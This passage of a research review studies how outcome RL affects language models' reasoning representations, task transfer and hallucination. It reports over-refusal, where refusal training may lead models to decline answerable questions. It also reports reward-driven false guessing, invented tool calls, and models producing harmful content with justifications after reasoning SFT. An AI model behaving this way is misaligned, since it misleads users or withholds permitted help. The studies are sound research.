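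Because each copy gets a new probe, a flat score could hide a reorganised representation. Ravulapalli and Chadha distinguish a probe that stays fixed across training from one refitted to every copy, because a refitted probe can follow information that has moved to a different direction. Bangera and Gupta's second test makes such a reorganisation unlikely. They trained a probe to distinguish early copies from late ones by their activations. It was near chance at the intermediate steps but reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the token that gave the final answer. RL had changed the activations at the answer but, as far as a linear probe could detect, hardly changed them during the reasoning.

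This is the clearest evidence against the fourth proposition, but accuracy rose by only 3.3 points over the whole period, so there was little improvement for the activations to explain. The first copy had already gone through 200 steps of RL, and Du and colleagues found that most of the change in their model's features happened within the first 50. The probe's score also had little room to rise. When trained on more examples, the probe reached 0.98 at its best layer in all five copies that the researchers examined this way.

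*Why2Speak* (2026) compared a model that decides whether to act or abstain, before any RL, with two versions of it trained by RL. Probes could barely read the decision in any of the three models before the chain of thought, but afterward they could read it in all three at about the same depth. RL therefore didn't appear to change where in the network the decision formed, or when.

None of these probes could detect two separate mechanisms for addition merging into one, the kind of improvement Kumar and colleagues would look for, because a network that adds pencils and chickens in different ways can still encode the correct total equally well for both. A researcher would have to find the mechanism that adds pencils, disable it, and check whether the model could still add chickens, both before and after RL. Du and colleagues come closest to this experiment. They found that disabling one set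 of features hurt arithmetic on two different tests, but they disabled those features only in models already trained with RL.

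## Do the gains reach other tasks and factual knowledge?

If outcome RL gives a model a better general representation of reasoning, the model should also improve on tasks that RL never rewarded. After training on mathematics, it might get better at planning or programming, and perhaps make fewer factual mistakes. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network, but scores on a new task can also rise for other reasons. In the experiments of Shi, Han and colleagues, for example, the largest gain outside mathematics probably came from learning to give answers in the expected format.

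### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the models they started from. They used tests of mathematics, tests of other reasoning (such as programming and planning), and tests that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). For each group g of tests, they averaged the relative gains and divided by the gain in mathematics:

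$$\Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}}-R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}},\qquad TI_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Here B_g is the set of tests in the group and R_b is the score on test b. If a model's scores rise by an average of 50% in mathematics and 10% in programming and planning, its transfer index for programming and planning is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at those tasks.

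Most of the models that had improved at mathematics failed to transfer their gains, and the best predictor of failure was the training method. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the detailed results had a negative transfer index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. RL gains usually transferred, but most of the models were trained with SFT, so most failed. The failures were mainly on these tasks, and eight of the nine SFT models improved at other kinds of reasoning.

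These models differed in much more than their training method, so Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, and the other by GRPO with rewards for correct answers. Both improved greatly on AIME 2024, from 13.0% to 52.0% with SFT and 55.7% with RL. The table gives their scores outside mathematics, in per cent:

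| Test | Subject | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
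| HaluEval | Recognising false content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered six of the eight. But the transfer index makes RL's gains look larger than they are, because it heavily weights tests on which the base model scored very low. For the first four tests, the scores in the table give an index of about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT (the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6). Without ACPBench, these fall to about 15 and zero. For the last four tests, RL's index is 29, but it falls to about 5 without CoQA. The index is also higher for models that barely improve at mathematics. A second SFT version, trained on solutions without long reasoning, improved little at mathematics, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5.

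RL therefore preserved the model's other abilities and added some gains, especially in science and programming. SFT's losses may also be partly due to the format of its answers. HaluEval tests whether a model can distinguish factual content from false content, so a score of 2.3% is far below what guessing should achieve. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the SFT model's choices differed from the base model's top choices at 158 tokens, compared with 14 for the RL model. The SFT model's differing choices included "Wait" and "Alternatively". A model that writes this way may never give the short answer that the test requires.

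Huan and colleagues also measured how far training moved the models' activations. RL moved them less than SFT did on mathematics, but the two moved them about equally far on tasks that need little reasoning (36.9 and 38.2 on their scale). Only SFT damaged performance on those tasks, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the difference. Where RL left the activations closer to the base model's, this is better evidence that it preserved old abilities than that it created a better representation.

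### The same data, different results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the RL experiment with Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. They used the same Qwen base model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The table gives the change after RL in percentage points:

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
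|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| ACPBench | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HeadQA | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| CoQA | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| MC-TACO | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| IFEval | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

The Qwen base model scored 54.3% on ACPBench in this experiment and 10.7% in the earlier one, so most of the original 55-point gain probably came from how the test was set up rather than from better planning. The Gemma model got slightly worse on most tests, but it had gained only about two points on MATH-500, so it had little improvement to transfer.

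Cheng and colleagues found signs of transfer that format can't easily explain. On BoxNet, an artificial reasoning task not used in training, RL on mathematics raised the Qwen model's first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. RL also changed how the model approached some programming problems. On one problem about finding patterns in text, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL model's 16 used binary search, a faster method.

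Cheng and colleagues explain this as a change in which strategies the model prefers. Rewards in mathematics make some strategies more common, which improves performance on other tasks where those strategies work. Performance falls on tasks that need a strategy that training has made rarer. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in equal-sized samples of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question, but 16 answers are too few to show that the strategy was new.

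Other work has found less transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that RL on mathematics brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL preserved other skills better than SFT did but improved them only a little.

### Can imitation transfer as well?

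The poor results for SFT may come from too little training. Huan and colleagues went through their SFT data one and a half times. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same base model and reproduced the weak transfer after one pass through 20,000 mathematics solutions. After eight passes, though, the model's score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval. Several scores fell early in training before recovering, so researchers who stop training early could mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one.

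Even training on solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the model's GPQA-Diamond score to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits such as checking and backtracking. Weaker models mostly learned to write longer answers. SFT on long reasoning also made models more likely to produce harmful content, and their reasoning sometimes included justifications for it.

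The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that GRPO samples several answers to each problem, while SFT experiments often use only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks in other subjects. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse than RL when trained on about 15,000 correct answers, but almost caught up when trained on 39,000. It matched RL when trained on about 138,000 answers, as many as RL had used. About 98,000 of these were wrong, but they may have contained useful steps.

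With the best mixture of data, SFT did better than RL, but 90% of that mixture came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained with RL. The result therefore shows that a model can learn transferable methods by imitation, but not that it could have learned them if no model had been trained with RL. About 8 of RL's 10 points also came from three tests on which the base model did poorly. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, RL raised the base model's score of 9.2% to 45.7%, while SFT on a stronger model's answers lowered it to 1.1%. Scores that low on a multiple-choice test again suggest problems with the answer format.

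Gains from RL sometimes transfer to other tasks when gains from SFT don't, even when the base model already handles the format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims and then tested it on GSM8K's school math problems. The base model scored 83%, the SFT model 82%, and the RL model 88%. School arithmetic is fairly close to the training task, so this is evidence of transfer within mathematics.

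### Fewer false statements?

The LessWrong user PapersToAGI predicted that reasoning models should make fewer false statements even when they write no reasoning first. Testing this requires counting wrong answers separately from refusals. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong before training. If after training it gets 30 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 60, its accuracy has fallen, but it makes far fewer false statements.

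Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, measured accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two tests of factual knowledge. Hallucination is the usual term for a model's invented or false statements. Their comparison includes three models that went through RL without SFT first:

| Starting model | RL model | SimpleQA before → after | TriviaQA before → after |
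|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |

The results conflict with the general idea behind the prediction, but the models were free to reason before answering. Yao and colleagues found that such models often repeated the same flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. A model can make either mistake and still have the fact stored, so a 30-point drop doesn't mean that RL erased 30% of its knowledge.

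Yao and colleagues also conclude that SFT followed by RL makes models more factual. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. But V3 is a finished chat model, not the base model from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which measures how much writing out the reasoning helps rather than the effect of training.

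Company reports from the same period also conflict. According to Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek-AI reported better factual accuracy for R1, while OpenAI reported more hallucination in o3 than in its predecessor o1. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models gave false answers much more often on three tests after reasoning training. But many of those models had learned by SFT, so the paper doesn't isolate the effect of RL. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

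*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL to use software tools, with and without written reasoning, and measured how often the model made up tool calls. The rate was 34.8% before training and 41.4% after RL without written reasoning. It reached 90.2% when the model was trained with the same data and reward but had to reason before each action. RL alone therefore raised the rate slightly, contrary to the prediction, and most of the increase came with the written reasoning. The result may not extend to factual knowledge, because inventing a tool is a different mistake from getting a date wrong.

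### Rewarding guesses

A model can make more false statements after RL without knowing any less. Under the usual reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p on average and refusing earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of success is worth making. If a wrong answer cost one point instead, answering would earn

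$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

and guessing would pay only when p was above 50%.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on mathematics problems and told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After RL, all four models refused word problems with no possible answer less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

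The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a number needed for the solution, and rewarded the models only for refusing those problems. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of a separate set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 1% after ordinary RL. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal rate was 70%, also compared with 1%. The new training problems contained no facts about aliens, so the change must have come from the reward and the examples of when to refuse, not from new factual knowledge.

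After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2 points on GSM8K and by 8 points on AMC23, a set of harder competition problems. The reward may explain why accuracy fell more on the harder problems. Suppose that, by a model's estimate, a problem has a 10% chance of having no answer, and the model has only a 5% chance of solving it if there is one. Refusing then brings a higher average reward than trying. Shi, Zhao and Song also didn't test factual questions that do have answers, so their models may have learned to refuse some questions they could have answered correctly.

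### Finding facts the model already stores

RL on mathematics has little opportunity to teach a model new facts, but it could help the model retrieve facts that it already stores.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval in Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with written reasoning switched on and off. The weights stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from better use of what the model had already learned. Reasoning improved accuracy on simple factual questions, in some cases nearly doubling pass@k, and the advantage often grew as the number of attempts increased, up to 100. Questions that required several steps didn't benefit noticeably more than questions about a single fact.

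Part of the benefit came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a set of SimpleQA questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, even though the added text contained no information. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole benefit. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetitions made the results worse.

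The content of the reasoning mattered more. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away its answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. Recalling related facts apparently made the right one easier to find. However, reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

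Pass@k can also rise because a model makes more varied guesses. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates this from two other ways that reasoning could help. A model might infer an answer from related facts. For example, if it knows that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a club there, hosted new bands, it might work out that Oasis played at the Boardwalk. Or reasoning might help it retrieve a fact that it has stored but can't produce when asked directly. To tell these apart, the study separately tests whether the model has stored the fact, and it concludes that reasoning mainly helps with retrieval. Retrieval should also produce correct answers more consistently across attempts than lucky guessing would.

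RL on factual questions can improve a model's recall of what it knows, but models don't seem to learn this fully from their usual reasoning training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 points on another factual test. The same instruction didn't help on MATH, where the model presumably already reasoned this way. RL with rewards for correct factual answers then taught a model to reason in ways that improved its recall.

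PapersToAGI predicts that learning to reason will make a model more factual as a side effect. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It used RL on questions about single facts, with written reasoning forbidden, and attributes the resulting improvements mainly to better recall. But it rewarded factual answers directly. A test of the prediction would reward only mathematics or programming, then ask factual questions with written reasoning forbidden, and count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.
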